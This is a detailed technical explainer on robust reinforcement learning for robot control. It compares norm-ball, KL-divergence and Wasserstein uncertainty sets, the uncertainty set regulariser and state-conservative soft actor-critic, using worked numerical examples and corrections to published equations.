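The general proof covers uncertainty sets that are balls in any norm. It starts from the fact that the robust value function is the largest function v that satisfies v ≤ r + γE[v] under every model in the set. All these inequalities hold if the worst one does, and a standard theorem of convex analysis replaces the worst case with a penalty on v.

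Using the penalty is much faster than solving an explicit minimisation at every step. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, compares the time taken to plan a route through a grid of 25 cells. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds, planning with the penalty took 0.03, and planning with explicit minimisation took 118.6. The paper also adds the penalty to Q-learning, a method that learns Q from experience without being given the transition probabilities. On a grid of 100 cells, the penalised version learned within 4 seconds, while the version with explicit minimisation needed more than 2 minutes.

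### Why randomness alone covers only the rewards

Many algorithms already use a penalty or bonus that depends on the policy. Soft actor-critic, for instance, rewards randomness with a bonus proportional to the policy's *entropy*, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). Policies trained this way are often fairly robust, which raises the question of whether the entropy bonus already provides the same robustness as solving a robust MDP.

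Derman and colleagues fix the dynamics and let only the rewards vary. If the opponent may change the rewards of the actions in a state by a vector of length at most α, the same argument as before gives a deduction of α‖π_s‖, where π_s is the list of action probabilities in that state. The norm ‖π_s‖ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so the random policy loses about 29% less. This is because the opponent has to set the rewards before the policy draws its action, and so cannot know which action to penalise.

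They obtain the entropy bonus from a different set, in which the reward of action a is at least ln(1/π(a|s)) above its nominal value. This set is odd because it depends on the policy and, with finitely many actions, contains no reward below the nominal one. It explains the bonus mathematically, but an engineer worried about wrong rewards would hardly choose it.

Penalties of this kind leave out the values of the next states. Picture a robot that walks once across an open floor and once along a ledge, with the same action probabilities in both places. The entropy bonus is the same, although a small slip costs almost nothing on the floor and everything on the ledge. When the dynamics are uncertain too, the full deduction for a state-rectangular ball is

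‖π_s‖ ( α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖ )

with separate radii α_r for rewards and α_P for transitions. The "twice" in the titles refers to the combination of policy and value in this penalty. Eysenbach and Levine did derive some protection against changed dynamics from entropy, but Derman and colleagues consider that link weak and limited to specific uncertainty sets.

### Probabilities that no longer add up

The ball in the worked example contains impossible dynamics. To reach the deduction of 1.18, the opponent changes the three probabilities to 0.616, 0.149 and 0.083. They add up to 0.848 instead of 1, so about 15% of the time the robot reaches no next state and earns nothing more.

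In *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) objected that such a set is unrealistic and required the changes u to sum to zero. The opponent can then only move probability from one state to another. Adding the same number to every value no longer changes Σ u(s′)V(s′), so the deduction depends only on how the values differ from their mean. In the example the mean is 6 and the differences are 4, 0 and −4. Their norm is √32 = 5.66, so the deduction falls from 1.18 to 0.57. The opponent now moves about 7 percentage points from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities of 0.629, 0.2 and 0.171.

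The difference can be much larger than a factor of two. If all three next states were worth 10, no change in the dynamics could matter, yet the original formula would still subtract 0.1 × √300 = 1.73. If the three values were 110, 106 and 102, it would subtract 18.4, while the corrected deduction would stay at 0.57. The original penalty therefore depends on where zero is on the reward scale, which is unrelated to the robot's sensitivity to disturbances.

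The missing condition also explains a restriction in the proofs of Derman and colleagues. Among other things, they require

α < (1 − γ) / (γ√n)

where n is the number of states. A ball of radius α without the condition can raise the total probability to as much as 1 + α√n. Repeated application of the Bellman equation is only sure to settle down if the discount outweighs this growth, that is, if γ(1 + α√n) is below 1, which is the same inequality. For γ = 0.99 and only three states, α has to stay below 0.006, so the radius of 0.1 in the example would be far too large for a task with many steps. Under Kumar and colleagues' condition, the total is always 1 and this restriction disappears. The radius only has to be small enough that no probability becomes negative.

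Derman and colleagues accept that the correction makes policies less conservative, but they point out that it requires more computation. For the common norms, the extra computation is small. Kumar and colleagues found that their corrected version with a Euclidean ball took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary planning on random problems with 10 to 100 states. They also tested a state-rectangular set that limits the sum of the absolute changes. With 50 states, solving it by linear programming, a general-purpose optimisation method, took 4.9 million times as long as ordinary planning, while their formula took 1.2 times as long.

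### When the penalty changes what the robot does

A lower value doesn't by itself make a policy more robust. Kumar and colleagues show that the best action in a state-action-rectangular robust MDP is the one that maximises

Q₀(s, a) − γ β(s, a) κ(V)

where Q₀ is the reward plus the discounted expected value under the nominal model, β is the radius of the ball and κ(V) measures the spread of the value function. The spread is a single number for the whole state space. If the radius is also the same everywhere, the formula subtracts the same amount from every action in every state, and the ranking of the actions stays as it was. The robust values are lower by a constant, but the robust policy is simply the ordinary one.

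Something similar happens with *contamination sets*, which Wang and Zou used in 2021. Here the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ the opponent puts the robot in any state at all. The opponent always picks the worst state, so the robust expected value is

(1 − δ) E₀[ V(s′) ] + δ min V

The last term is the same for every action, and the remaining terms describe an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − δ), which is 0.891 for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. Protecting against the worst case therefore amounts to discounting future rewards more heavily.

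The penalty becomes useful when it varies from state to state. Kumar and colleagues achieve this by excluding impossible transitions. For example, if a robot moves one cell at a time on a grid, a disturbance should not let it jump across the map. The penalty then depends on the spread of values over only the states that can come next.

Suppose the agent can choose between the action from the example, with next-state values 10, 6 and 2, and a second action with next-state values 8.5, 8 and 7.5. The probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the opponent can shift probability only among the three states each action can lead to. Under the nominal model, the first action is slightly better, with 8.4 against 8.3. A radius of 0.1 lowers the first action's value by 0.57 to 7.83, but the second's by only 0.07 to 8.23, so the robust policy chooses the second. A roboticist would want the policy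 to give up 0.1 in expected value to avoid a situation in which a small change in the dynamics greatly reduces the value.

### Continuous states

The norm is a sum over all states, and a robot has too many states to compute it. ANYmal D's state has 45 numbers. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁵ states, and in reality the numbers vary continuously. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) make this objection to the penalties of Derman and colleagues and of Wang and Zou, which both require a calculation over infinitely many values when states are continuous.

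In their extended paper, Derman and colleagues make training feasible by estimating the norm from a random batch of recorded states and smoothing the estimate over time. The estimate has two weaknesses. It sums squared values without dividing by their number, so a batch four times as large gives a norm about twice as large, and the radius has to shrink to compensate. It is also a single number for the whole batch, so, as with the constant penalty, a transition beside a ledge gets the same deduction as one on the open floor.

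A norm of probability changes also does not depend on how far apart the states are. Moving 5% of the probability to a state where the robot's knee is bent one degree more counts the same as moving it to a state where the robot lies on its back.

*DR-SAC*, a robust version of soft actor-critic by Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), avoids the sum over states by measuring the size of a disturbance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence). For a disturbed distribution p, this is the average of ln(p/p₀) over next states drawn from p. If the divergence may be at most δ, the worst expected value equals

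max over β ≥ 0 of { −β ln E₀[ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βδ }

This formula replaces the opponent's choice of a whole distribution with a search for the best value of one number, β, and an average over next states from the nominal model. In the worked example with δ = 0.02, the best β is about 14.4. The robust value is 7.85, a deduction of 0.55, and the opponent's probabilities are about 0.61, 0.23 and 0.15.

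Solving for β separately at every state and action is slow, so Cui and colleagues train a network that outputs a suitable β for any pair. This cut training time to less than 2% of the exact method's. A second problem is that the fixed set of recordings they learn from usually contains only one next state for each state and action. With a single next state, the formula returns that state's value with no deduction, so they train a generative network on the recordings to produce several plausible next states for each pair.

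Cui and colleagues trained policies on five simulated tasks and then changed the dynamics or added noise. The largest gain came in a simulated moon landing with engines 30% weaker than in training, where DR-SAC earned 9.8 times the reward of ordinary soft actor-critic. DR-SAC took at most 2.6 times as long to train. The proofs cover only finite sets of actions, although the tests used continuous actions.

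KL divergence is seriously limited for unforeseen disturbances because it is infinite whenever p gives probability to an outcome that is impossible under p₀. Suppose a deterministic simulator predicts that the mass on the rail will move at exactly 0.50 m/s after the next step. However large δ is, the uncertainty set contains only that prediction, so the robust value equals the ordinary one. A heavier mass that reaches 0.498 m/s lies outside the set. DR-SAC can protect against such a shift only to the extent that its generative network already assigns probability to the slower speed.

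### Sets based on distance

The *Wasserstein distance* takes the distance between states into account. It treats a distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Formally,

W(p, p₀) = min over couplings of E[ d(s′, s̃) ]

Here d is a distance between states, s̃ is a next state under the nominal model and s′ is one under the disturbed dynamics. A *coupling* specifies how much probability moves from each s̃ to each s′. Versions of higher order k average the k-th power of the distance and then take the k-th root, so moving even a little probability a long way greatly increases the result.

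A Wasserstein uncertainty set contains all dynamics within distance ε of the nominal ones. On the rail, a mass 20% too heavy gains 0.00167 m/s less speed per step, and that shortfall is its distance. Any larger ε includes the heavier mass, even though the simulator is deterministic. As with an opponent's force, the cause of the shortfall doesn't matter. But someone has to choose ε and decide how to compare different kinds of error, such as errors in speed and angle.

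Kuang and colleagues use a dual form of the worst case that avoids a search over distributions. For the first-order distance it reads

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E₀[ min over s′ of ( V(s′) + λ d(s′, s̃) ) ] − λε }

The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each nominal next state s̃, the opponent chooses the state s′ that minimises V(s′) plus λ times the distance from s̃ to s′. If λ is at least the steepest slope L of the value function, moving away from s̃ never lowers this sum. The inner minimum is then V(s̃), and the whole expression equals E₀[V] − λε. Setting λ = L shows that the deduction is at most εL, so a Wasserstein disturbance can do little harm where the value function is flat.

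In the worked example, if the three states lie 1 cm apart on a line, with the best at one end and the worst at the other, the value falls by 4 per centimetre. A set with ε = 0.1 cm allows the opponent to move 10% of the probability from the best state to the middle one, which lowers the expected value by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The dual form gives the same result, since its maximum, at λ = 4, is 8.4 − 0.4 = 8.0. If the states were 10 cm apart, the slope would be 0.4 per centimetre and the deduction only 0.04. The norm and KL divergence don't depend on this spacing.

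The inner minimum also smooths the value function, because its result can't change by more than λ per unit of distance, whatever V looks like. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that this smoothing is specific to Wasserstein sets. It gives an example in which the robust Bellman equation is identical to the ordinary one and the value function remains unboundedly steep. Robust methods therefore don't all favour gently sloping values.

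Algorithms for these sets are recent. Neufeld and Sester published a Q-learning method in 2024. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes Wasserstein sets in its methods for tasks without an end, where the aim is a high average reward per step. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) derives formulas for improving a policy directly, and an actor-critic method, for tasks of fixed length. Its gradient has a part that the usual one lacks, because changing the policy alters later values, which in turn affect the worst-case transition.

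The dual form still requires a search for the worst s′ around every nominal next state. Kuang and colleagues use the dual form to motivate their state-conservative penalty, which replaces this search with the slope of the value function.

### The uncertainty set regulariser

Zhang and colleagues take another way out. They describe the dynamics by a formula with a limited number of parameters w, such as friction coefficients, and let the opponent change the parameters instead of the probabilities. The transition model is p(s′ | s, a; w), and the nominal parameters are w̄. For a small change w̃, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

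p(s′; w̄ + w̃) ≈ p(s′; w̄) + w̃ · ∇p(s′; w̄)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w. The expected value now depends linearly on w̃, just as it depended linearly on u before, and the same duality applies. If w̃ may have a Euclidean length of at most α, their robust Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ∫ p(s′; w̄) V(s′) ds′ − α ∫ ‖∇p(s′; w̄) V(s′)‖ ds′

The norm is now taken over a vector with only one entry per parameter. The remaining integrals are over next states, and a program can estimate them by sampling.

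The last term takes the norm for each next state and then integrates, so in effect the opponent may choose a different w̃ for every outcome. If the opponent had to choose a single w̃, the term would be α times the norm of the integral, which is never larger and is often much smaller. Suppose the value is 10 in every state and the model is a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an uncertain mean. Shifting the mean can't do any harm, but the published formula subtracts about 8α. Kumar and colleagues found the same over-conservatism in the original norm penalty.

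Model-free algorithms such as soft actor-critic have no transition formula to differentiate, so Zhang and colleagues substitute a Gaussian distribution for each recorded step. It is centred on the observed next state, and the user sets its width. The parameters that the opponent can shift now include the centre of the Gaussian, rather than masses or friction coefficients. Shifting the centre displaces the next state, much as in a Wasserstein set. The critic's training target includes the penalty, and the actor trains as usual.

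The shape of the uncertainty set is still open. A ball treats all parameters alike, although some may hardly affect the robot. Zhang and colleagues build an *adversarial uncertainty set* for each step, which gives more room to the parameters that matter most for the value:

1. Draw a next state s′ from the nominal model. The program writes it as the mean plus scaled random noise, so that it can trace how s′ depends on the parameters.
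2. Compute the value V(s′) with the value network.
3. Differentiate backwards through the network and the model to get g, the gradient of V(s′) with respect to w.
4. Divide g by its length, which gives a direction d of length 1.
5. Allow all changes αw̃ for which the vector with entries w̃ᵢ/dᵢ has length at most 1.

The resulting set is an ellipsoid, wide along sensitive parameters and narrow along the others. With the local Gaussian, the part of g that corresponds to the mean is the slope of the value function at the next state, so the set is widest in the directions in which a displaced state would lose the most value.

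Zhang and colleagues illustrate the adversarial set with a particle that moves across a plane towards a target. Two coefficients, both nominally 1, scale its horizontal and vertical movement. At the point (4, 3), the best action is (−0.8, −0.6), so the particle's movement depends more on the horizontal coefficient. For α = 1, they report an ellipse with half-widths of 0.8 horizontally and 0.6 vertically. Applying the chain rule to their formulas instead gives 0.87 and 0.49, a more elongated ellipse. Both ellipses lie inside the circle of radius 1 that the ordinary Euclidean set would use. Because no entry of d can exceed 1, the adversarial set never covers a disturbance that the Euclidean ball of the same α leaves out. Its advantage is that it allows less variation in parameters that have little effect, which may permit a larger α before ordinary performance suffers. It had the best average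 rank in most of their simulated tests.

Derman and colleagues also object that a set of physical parameters isn't rectangular, since the same friction applies in every state, and that Zhang and colleagues don't prove that their equation yields the true robust value. The equation takes the worst parameters anew at every step, as if friction could change 50 times a second. This pessimism may even help against unforeseen disturbances, because wind and foot slip do change from step to step.

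The size of the set remains a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues raised α until performance in the undisturbed simulator started to drop, which gave values between 0.00001 and 0.0005 for the adversarial set in their simulated benchmark. This procedure needs no knowledge of the coming disturbance, but it sets α by how much caution the task tolerates in the simulator, which may be more or less than the real robot needs.

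## How does state-conservative policy optimisation work?

*State-conservative policy optimisation* (SCPO; Kuang et al., AAAI 2022) trains a policy in one undisturbed simulator, without a list of uncertain parameters or a trained opponent.

### From bad dynamics to bad states

A heavier leg, a worn bearing and a gust of wind can each affect a robot's future only by changing which state comes next. Kuang and colleagues therefore guard against bad states near the predicted one, without specifying what might cause them. This makes the opponent's problem much smaller, because the opponent chooses only a state, which is 45 numbers for ANYmal D, instead of a whole probability distribution over next states.

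They call the resulting decision problem a *state-conservative MDP*. Each step goes as follows:

1. The simulator's dynamics p₀ produce a next state s̃.
2. An opponent moves the robot from s̃ to the worst state in B(s̃), the set of all states within a distance ε of s̃. Call this worst state s′.
3. The robot observes s′, takes the action that its policy chooses for s′, and earns the reward for that state and action.
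4. The simulator's dynamics continue from s′.

The opponent also moves the starting state s₀. Let U(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that the policy takes in state s. The policy's score is then

J_ε(π) = E[ min over s′ in B(s₀) of U(s′) ]

and Q satisfies the *state-conservative Bellman equation*

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over s′ in B(s̃) of U(s′) ], with s̃ drawn from p₀(· | s, a)

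With ε = 0, the opponent can't move anything and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

The opponent's small changes to the state add up because each step starts from the changed state. Suppose the opponent may change the speed of the mass on the rail by 0.00144 m/s per step. After 100 steps at full push, the mass moves at 0.856 m/s instead of 1 m/s, as it would if it were about 17% heavier. Unlike extra weight, the opponent can also slow the mass down while the motor is off.

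Kuang and colleagues derive this equation by applying the dual form of the Wasserstein worst case to a single recorded next state s̃. If U is convex (curved upwards, like a bowl), a suitable penalty λ per unit of distance keeps the opponent within ε, and the dual form equals the minimum of U over B(s̃). Value functions are not always convex, so the derivation motivates the equation but does not prove that the two problems are the same. They are the same if all the dynamics are deterministic, but can differ if the dynamics are random, because a Wasserstein set may also allow a small chance of landing far away.

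A program can solve the equation the same way as the robust Bellman equation, by applying it repeatedly to a guess for Q. If the guess is wrong by at most e everywhere, its minimum over nearby states is also wrong by at most e, so discounting still shrinks the error in every round.

*State-conservative policy iteration* alternates this evaluation with an improvement step, which assigns to each state s the action distribution

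π_new(· | s) = argmax over π of { min over s′ in B(s) of E[ Q(s′, a) ] }, with a drawn from π

The same action distribution must be used for every state in the neighbourhood of s. This is stricter than the problem requires, because the robot knows which state it has reached and could choose a different action in each one. The proof that the new policy is never worse than the old one does not account for this difference. When they train neural networks, Kuang and colleagues drop the stricter rule and let the action depend on s′.

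### A real displacement, correctly observed

In a state-conservative MDP, an opponent moves the robot from s to a state s′ up to ε away. The robot observes s′ correctly, so its value is the average of Q(s′, a) with a drawn from π(· | s′). Training against false sensor readings also lets an opponent make a change of up to ε, but only to the reading. The robot acts on s′ while still at s, so its value is the average of Q(s, a) with a drawn from the same distribution.

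The two problems can favour opposite policies. Suppose a robot walks along a beam, where x is its distance from the middle in centimetres and the action a is how many centimetres it moves sideways. Let Q(x, a) = 10 − (x + a)², so the value is highest when the robot ends up in the middle. Under one policy, the robot always steps back to where the middle appears to be (a = −x), and under another it never corrects its position (a = 0). The table shows each policy's value for a robot that starts in the middle when an opponent interferes by 1 cm.

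| Policy | Opponent moves the robot | Opponent falsifies the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steps back to the middle | 10 | 9 |
| Never corrects | 9 | 10 |

A robot should correct for a change in its position reading only if it has really moved. A defence against altered observations can therefore make a robot worse at handling a heavy leg or a slippery floor.

### Replacing the search with a slope

Finding the exact minimum over B(s̃) would require a search for every next state in every training step. Gradient descent within the neighbourhood could do this, but Kuang and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding, partly because each change to the state would require sampling new actions from the policy. They instead approximate U with a linear function.

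Kuang and colleagues normalise the state using means and standard deviations from a preliminary run of ordinary soft actor-critic on the same task. The neighbourhood B(s) is a box in which each normalised coordinate may change by up to ε, independently of the others.

For a small move from s to s′, Taylor's theorem gives

U(s′) ≈ U(s) + g₁(s′₁ − s₁) + g₂(s′₂ − s₂) + … + gₘ(s′ₘ − sₘ)

where gᵢ is the slope of U with respect to coordinate i. The opponent can minimise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the opponent lowers coordinate i by ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it raises the coordinate by ε. Either way the term becomes −ε|gᵢ|, so

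min over s′ in B(s) of U(s′) ≈ U(s) − ε( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₘ| ) = U(s) − ε‖∇U(s)‖₁

The sum of absolute slopes, ‖∇U‖₁, is the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient. Kuang and colleagues call the subtracted term a *gradient-based regulariser*. For ANYmal D the box has 2⁴⁵ corners, about 35 trillion, but the signs of the slopes identify the worst one without a search.

For a state with three coordinates, slopes (4, −2, 0.5) and ε = 0.005, the worst move is (−0.005, +0.005, −0.005), and the penalty is 0.005 × (4 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.0325. If the coordinates are body height, sideways speed and knee angle, with standard deviations of 4 cm, 0.2 m/s and 20°, this move lowers the body by 0.2 mm, adds 1 mm/s of sideways speed and reduces the knee angle by 0.1°. At 50 control steps a second, lowering the body by 0.2 mm at every step would add up to 1 cm per second if the robot did nothing about it.

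Suppose the robot reaches this state after earning a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 and U = 50, and leave the entropy bonus aside. The ordinary training target for the critic is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. With the penalty, it is 1 + 0.99 × (50 − 0.0325) = 50.468. The difference looks negligible, but as training goes on, U itself comes to include deductions for all the states that follow. If every later state had the same slopes, the deductions would add up to

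0.0325 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.0325 × 99 ≈ 3.2

which is more than 6% of the target.

The penalty can change what the robot does because slopes differ between states. Suppose one action leads to the edge of a ledge, where U is 50 and the absolute slopes add up to 40. Another action with the same reward leads to open floor, where U is 49.9 and the slopes add up to 4. The penalties are 0.2 and 0.02, which leaves 49.8 for the ledge and 49.88 for the floor, so the robot chooses the floor.

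The shape of the neighbourhood determines which norm the penalty uses. In a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the opponent would have to divide its movement among the coordinates, and the penalty in the example would be 0.005 × √(16 + 4 + 0.25) = 0.0225 instead of 0.0325. The box gives a more pessimistic penalty, and the difference between the two can grow with the number of coordinates.

The box also contains impossible states. Three of ANYmal D's coordinates form a vector of fixed length that gives the direction of gravity, but the opponent may stretch it. The critic has not been trained on such states, so its slope in that direction comes from how the network extrapolates.

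The approximation is good only where U is nearly straight across the box. To check this, Kuang and colleagues took a critic trained for a simulated one-legged hopper, picked a random state and two random perpendicular directions, and plotted how the value changed for moves of up to about 0.004 in each direction. The plot was close to a tilted plane, both for a deterministic policy and for an average over 1,000 sampled actions. However, they checked only one state for one robot. According to the formula in the figure's caption, they also kept the actions the policy would choose at the unmoved state, whereas in U the policy reacts to the move. The approximation also fails at the exact top of a peak, where the slope is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, however steeply the value falls on all sides.

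### How the policy's reaction enters the slope

A change of state affects U both directly and through the action that the policy chooses. Soft actor-critic computes its action as a = f(δ; s), where δ is random noise. For a given δ, the chain rule gives the slope of Q(s, f(δ; s)) as

∂Q/∂s + (∂f/∂s)ᵀ ∂Q/∂a

The term ∂Q/∂s describes how the value changes if the robot is displaced but keeps its action. The rest of the total slope comes from the policy's reaction. On the beam, a policy might correct half of any displacement, so that a = −x/2. At x = 1, the direct slope is −2(x + a) = −1. The slope with respect to the action is also −1, and the action changes by −0.5 per centimetre, so the reaction contributes +0.5. The total slope is therefore −0.5, which means that correcting half the displacement halves the penalty.

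The reaction term makes the penalty useful for training the actor. Kuang and colleagues use critics built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. This makes each critic piecewise linear, so within one piece ∂Q/∂s is constant and a slightly different action does not change it. If the slope were computed with the action held fixed, the penalty would therefore give the actor no training signal. With the reaction term, the actor can reduce the penalty by changing ∂f/∂s, which describes how its action responds to the state.

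The actor therefore learns reactions that offset a loss of value. On the beam, it would learn to correct more of the displacement. A penalty on how much the action changes with the state would instead teach it to correct less, because the penalty is lowest for a policy that never corrects.

If the actor took the best action in every state, ∂Q/∂a would be zero wherever that action was within the motors' limits, and the reaction term would vanish. This doesn't happen in practice because soft actor-critic draws actions at random around the preferred ones and training is never perfect.

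### SC-SAC step by step

SCPO can extend existing actor-critic algorithms that use continuous actions. Kuang and colleagues apply it to soft actor-critic and call the result *state-conservative soft actor-critic* (SC-SAC). SC-SAC adds the penalty and keeps the original algorithm's entropy bonus, which can prevent the policy from settling too early on a poor solution, according to OpenAI's guide *Soft Actor-Critic*.

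The program trains an actor and two critics, and keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic. It always uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, Q_min, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Training repeats these steps:

1. Collect data. The actor chooses an action in the undisturbed simulator, and the program stores the state s, action a, reward r and next state s̃.
2. Train the critics. The program draws 256 stored steps at random. For each one, the actor proposes an action ã for the next state s̃, and both critics move towards the target

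   y = r + γ( Q̄_min(s̃, ã) − ε‖∇Q̄_min(s̃, ã)‖₁ − α ln π(ã | s̃) )

   The bar marks the slowly changing copies, and α is the weight of the entropy bonus.
3. Train the actor. For the stored states s, the actor proposes new actions a and changes its weights to increase

   Q_min(s, a) − ε‖∇Q_min(s, a)‖₁ − α ln π(a | s)

4. Adjust α. The program raises α if the policy is less random than a preset level and lowers it if the policy is more random.
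5. Update the copies. Each copy moves 0.5% of the way towards its critic.

Without the two terms that contain ε, this is ordinary soft actor-critic. Kuang and colleagues kept its other settings, including the learning rate, the discount factor of 0.99 and the two hidden layers of 256 units in each network.

The penalty in the critic's target lowers the value of actions that lead to steep regions. Repeated updates carry this deduction back to earlier states, so the robot learns to start avoiding the ledge several steps before reaching it. The penalty in the actor's objective applies to the present state and favours actions that make the value less sensitive to a displacement.

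Data collection doesn't change, because the opponent's moves are represented only by a penalty in the formulas and the robot never experiences them. In principle, the same formulas could work with recordings from a real robot or with other learning algorithms. Kuang and colleagues list training from fixed recordings as future work.

But the critic has to infer its slopes from data about undisturbed motion, and the slopes can be inaccurate even when its value estimates are accurate. Suppose a critic's estimate is about 50 and oscillates around the true value with an amplitude of 0.1 and a period of 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate is off by at most 0.2%, but the slope of the error reaches 2π × 0.1 / 0.05 ≈ 12.6, about twice the summed slopes in the worked example.

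The penalty slows training, mainly because the program has to compute additional derivatives. In step 2 it treats the target as a fixed number and needs only the slope. In step 3 it has to differentiate the slope again, this time with respect to the actor's weights. On one graphics card, 1,000 training steps for the hopper took 22.75 seconds instead of 17.34, and the average increase over four tasks was about 32%. At that rate, the hopper's full million steps would take about 6.3 hours instead of 4.8. These times exclude the preliminary run that supplies the means and standard deviations, which is needed unless an engineer already has suitable data.

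The formulas in steps 2 and 3 differ from the printed ones only by including the norm. Kuang and colleagues derive the penalty with the norm, but their equations for SC-SAC subtract ε∇Q without it in both the preprint and the conference version. The printed equations therefore subtract a list of numbers from a single number, which is undefined. Adding up the slopes with their signs would give a single number, but it would not reliably penalise steepness. Slopes of (4, −2, 0.5) would give a penalty of only 0.0125, and the equally steep slopes (−4, 2, −0.5) would give a bonus of 0.0125. Kuang and colleagues almost certainly meant the norm, but neither version links to code that would confirm it.

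Even with the norm restored, the SC-SAC formulas don't quite match the derivation. The derivation averages Q over the policy's random actions and then takes the size of the slope, while the SC-SAC formulas take the slope for each sampled action and then average the sizes. If two equally likely values of the noise δ give slopes of +2 and −2, the averaged Q has a slope of 0, so the derivation subtracts nothing. Both slopes have size 2, so SC-SAC subtracts 2ε. On average, SC-SAC's penalty is at least as large as the derived one, and it can be much larger when the policy is very random.

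### Choosing ε

The neighbourhood size ε is the only new setting. Kuang and colleagues tried several values on the hopper, found that 0.005 worked best and used it for all their tasks. This value lets each coordinate of the state move by up to 0.5% of its standard deviation per step. In the earlier rail example, that is 0.00144 m/s, which is too small to cover the effect of a mass 20% too heavy.

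The physical meaning of ε depends on the preliminary run. For three of the four tasks, this run lasted a million steps and the program's memory held all of them, so the standard deviations include the clumsy movements of early training. They are probably larger than they would be for a finished gait, which makes the box larger too. Conversely, a coordinate that hardly varied in the preliminary run has a small standard deviation. If the simulated robot almost never leaned sideways, the opponent can hardly make it lean, and the policy gets little protection against a sideways push.

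On the hopper, ε values from 0.001 to 0.005 gave similar results, but 0.01 produced poor policies, so the best value was only a factor of two below a harmful one. For a new task, Kuang and colleagues recommend starting the search with an ε that makes the penalty about 0.5% of the original objective. This figure is unrelated to the 0.5% of a standard deviation.

In the worked example, U is 50, so the penalty under the rule would be 0.25. Since the absolute slopes add up to 6.5, ε would have to be 0.25/6.5 = 0.038, almost eight times the 0.005 used in the example. An ε of 0.005 fits the rule only if the absolute slopes add up to about U. In such a state, moving every coordinate by one standard deviation in the worst direction would reduce the value to about zero if the slopes stayed the same.

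A penalty of half a percent is also stronger than it seems. If it were exactly 0.5% of the value in every state, each update would multiply the next state's value by 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985 instead of 0.99. For a robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step, the value would fall from 100 to 67. In this special case the penalty would act only as a heavier discount, as with the contamination sets of Wang and Zou.

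The rule also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100 but leaves the slopes unchanged. The penalty becomes a smaller percentage of the objective, so the rule gives a larger ε even though the robot is no more sensitive than before. If the rewards are costs and a good policy's total is close to zero, the rule gives an ε close to zero. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change ε, because it multiplies both values and slopes by ten.

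An ε copied from another robot may need adjusting if the two robots use time steps of different lengths. At 100 steps per second, a wrong mass causes about half as much error per step as it does at 50, so the same ε protects against roughly twice as large a disturbance.

A search over ε needs a score to compare the candidates. Kuang and colleagues don't say whether 0.005 was the best value in the undisturbed hopper simulator or in simulators with altered mass and friction. If they compared values in the altered simulators, they made some use of the test disturbances to choose ε, even though they didn't use them in training. An engineer who can't test any disturbances can compare candidates only by their undisturbed performance. This may show that ε is too large, but it can hardly show that ε is too small.

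A physical estimate can help to set a lower limit on ε. The engineer picks a disturbance that the robot should certainly survive, computes how far it shifts each coordinate in one step, and divides each shift by that coordinate's standard deviation. The largest result is the smallest ε whose box contains the disturbance. For a mass on the rail that is 20% too heavy, this ε is 0.0058. The engineer therefore has to guess the size of the coming disturbance but not its source.

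## What does the state-conservative penalty guarantee?

Kuang and colleagues derive SCPO's state-conservative problem from a Wasserstein robust MDP, prove that evaluation converges and that each new policy is at least as good as the last, and then approximate the exact minimum using a gradient. Some of these steps have gaps, most of which are simple to repair. The repairs leave a real but narrow guarantee.

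### Equivalence with a robust MDP

If the simulator and the disturbed robot are both deterministic, each has one next state for a given state and action, and the Wasserstein distance between the two outcomes is the distance between those states. An opponent who may choose any dynamics within ε of the simulator's then has the same options as one who may move the next state by up to ε, so the two problems are identical.

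This equivalence fails if the opponent can randomise, even when the simulator is deterministic. Kuang and colleagues give the counterexample of a random transition with a small probability of leading to a distant state. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50 at γ = 0.99, and corrects small displacements without losing reward. It earns nothing more once it falls, and the nearest fallen state is 5 standard deviations away. With ε = 0.005, the state-conservative value stays at 50. A first-order Wasserstein opponent with the same ε can make the robot fall with probability 0.001 at every step, because 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. The value then drops to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 45.5. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an extreme case in which the opponent always gains by moving less probability farther, so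 no worst distribution exists.

The derivation also assumes that the value function is convex. Kuang and colleagues note that this can hold for tasks of fixed length with linear, deterministic rewards, dynamics and policies. But a balancing robot's value function usually has the opposite shape, with a peak where the robot is upright. For example, if U(s) = 10 − 50s² for s between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the worst state within ε of s = 0 has a value of 9.5. The first-order dual form, which the derivation treats as equivalent, gives 5 because it lets the opponent move 10% of the probability to the edge, where the value is −40.

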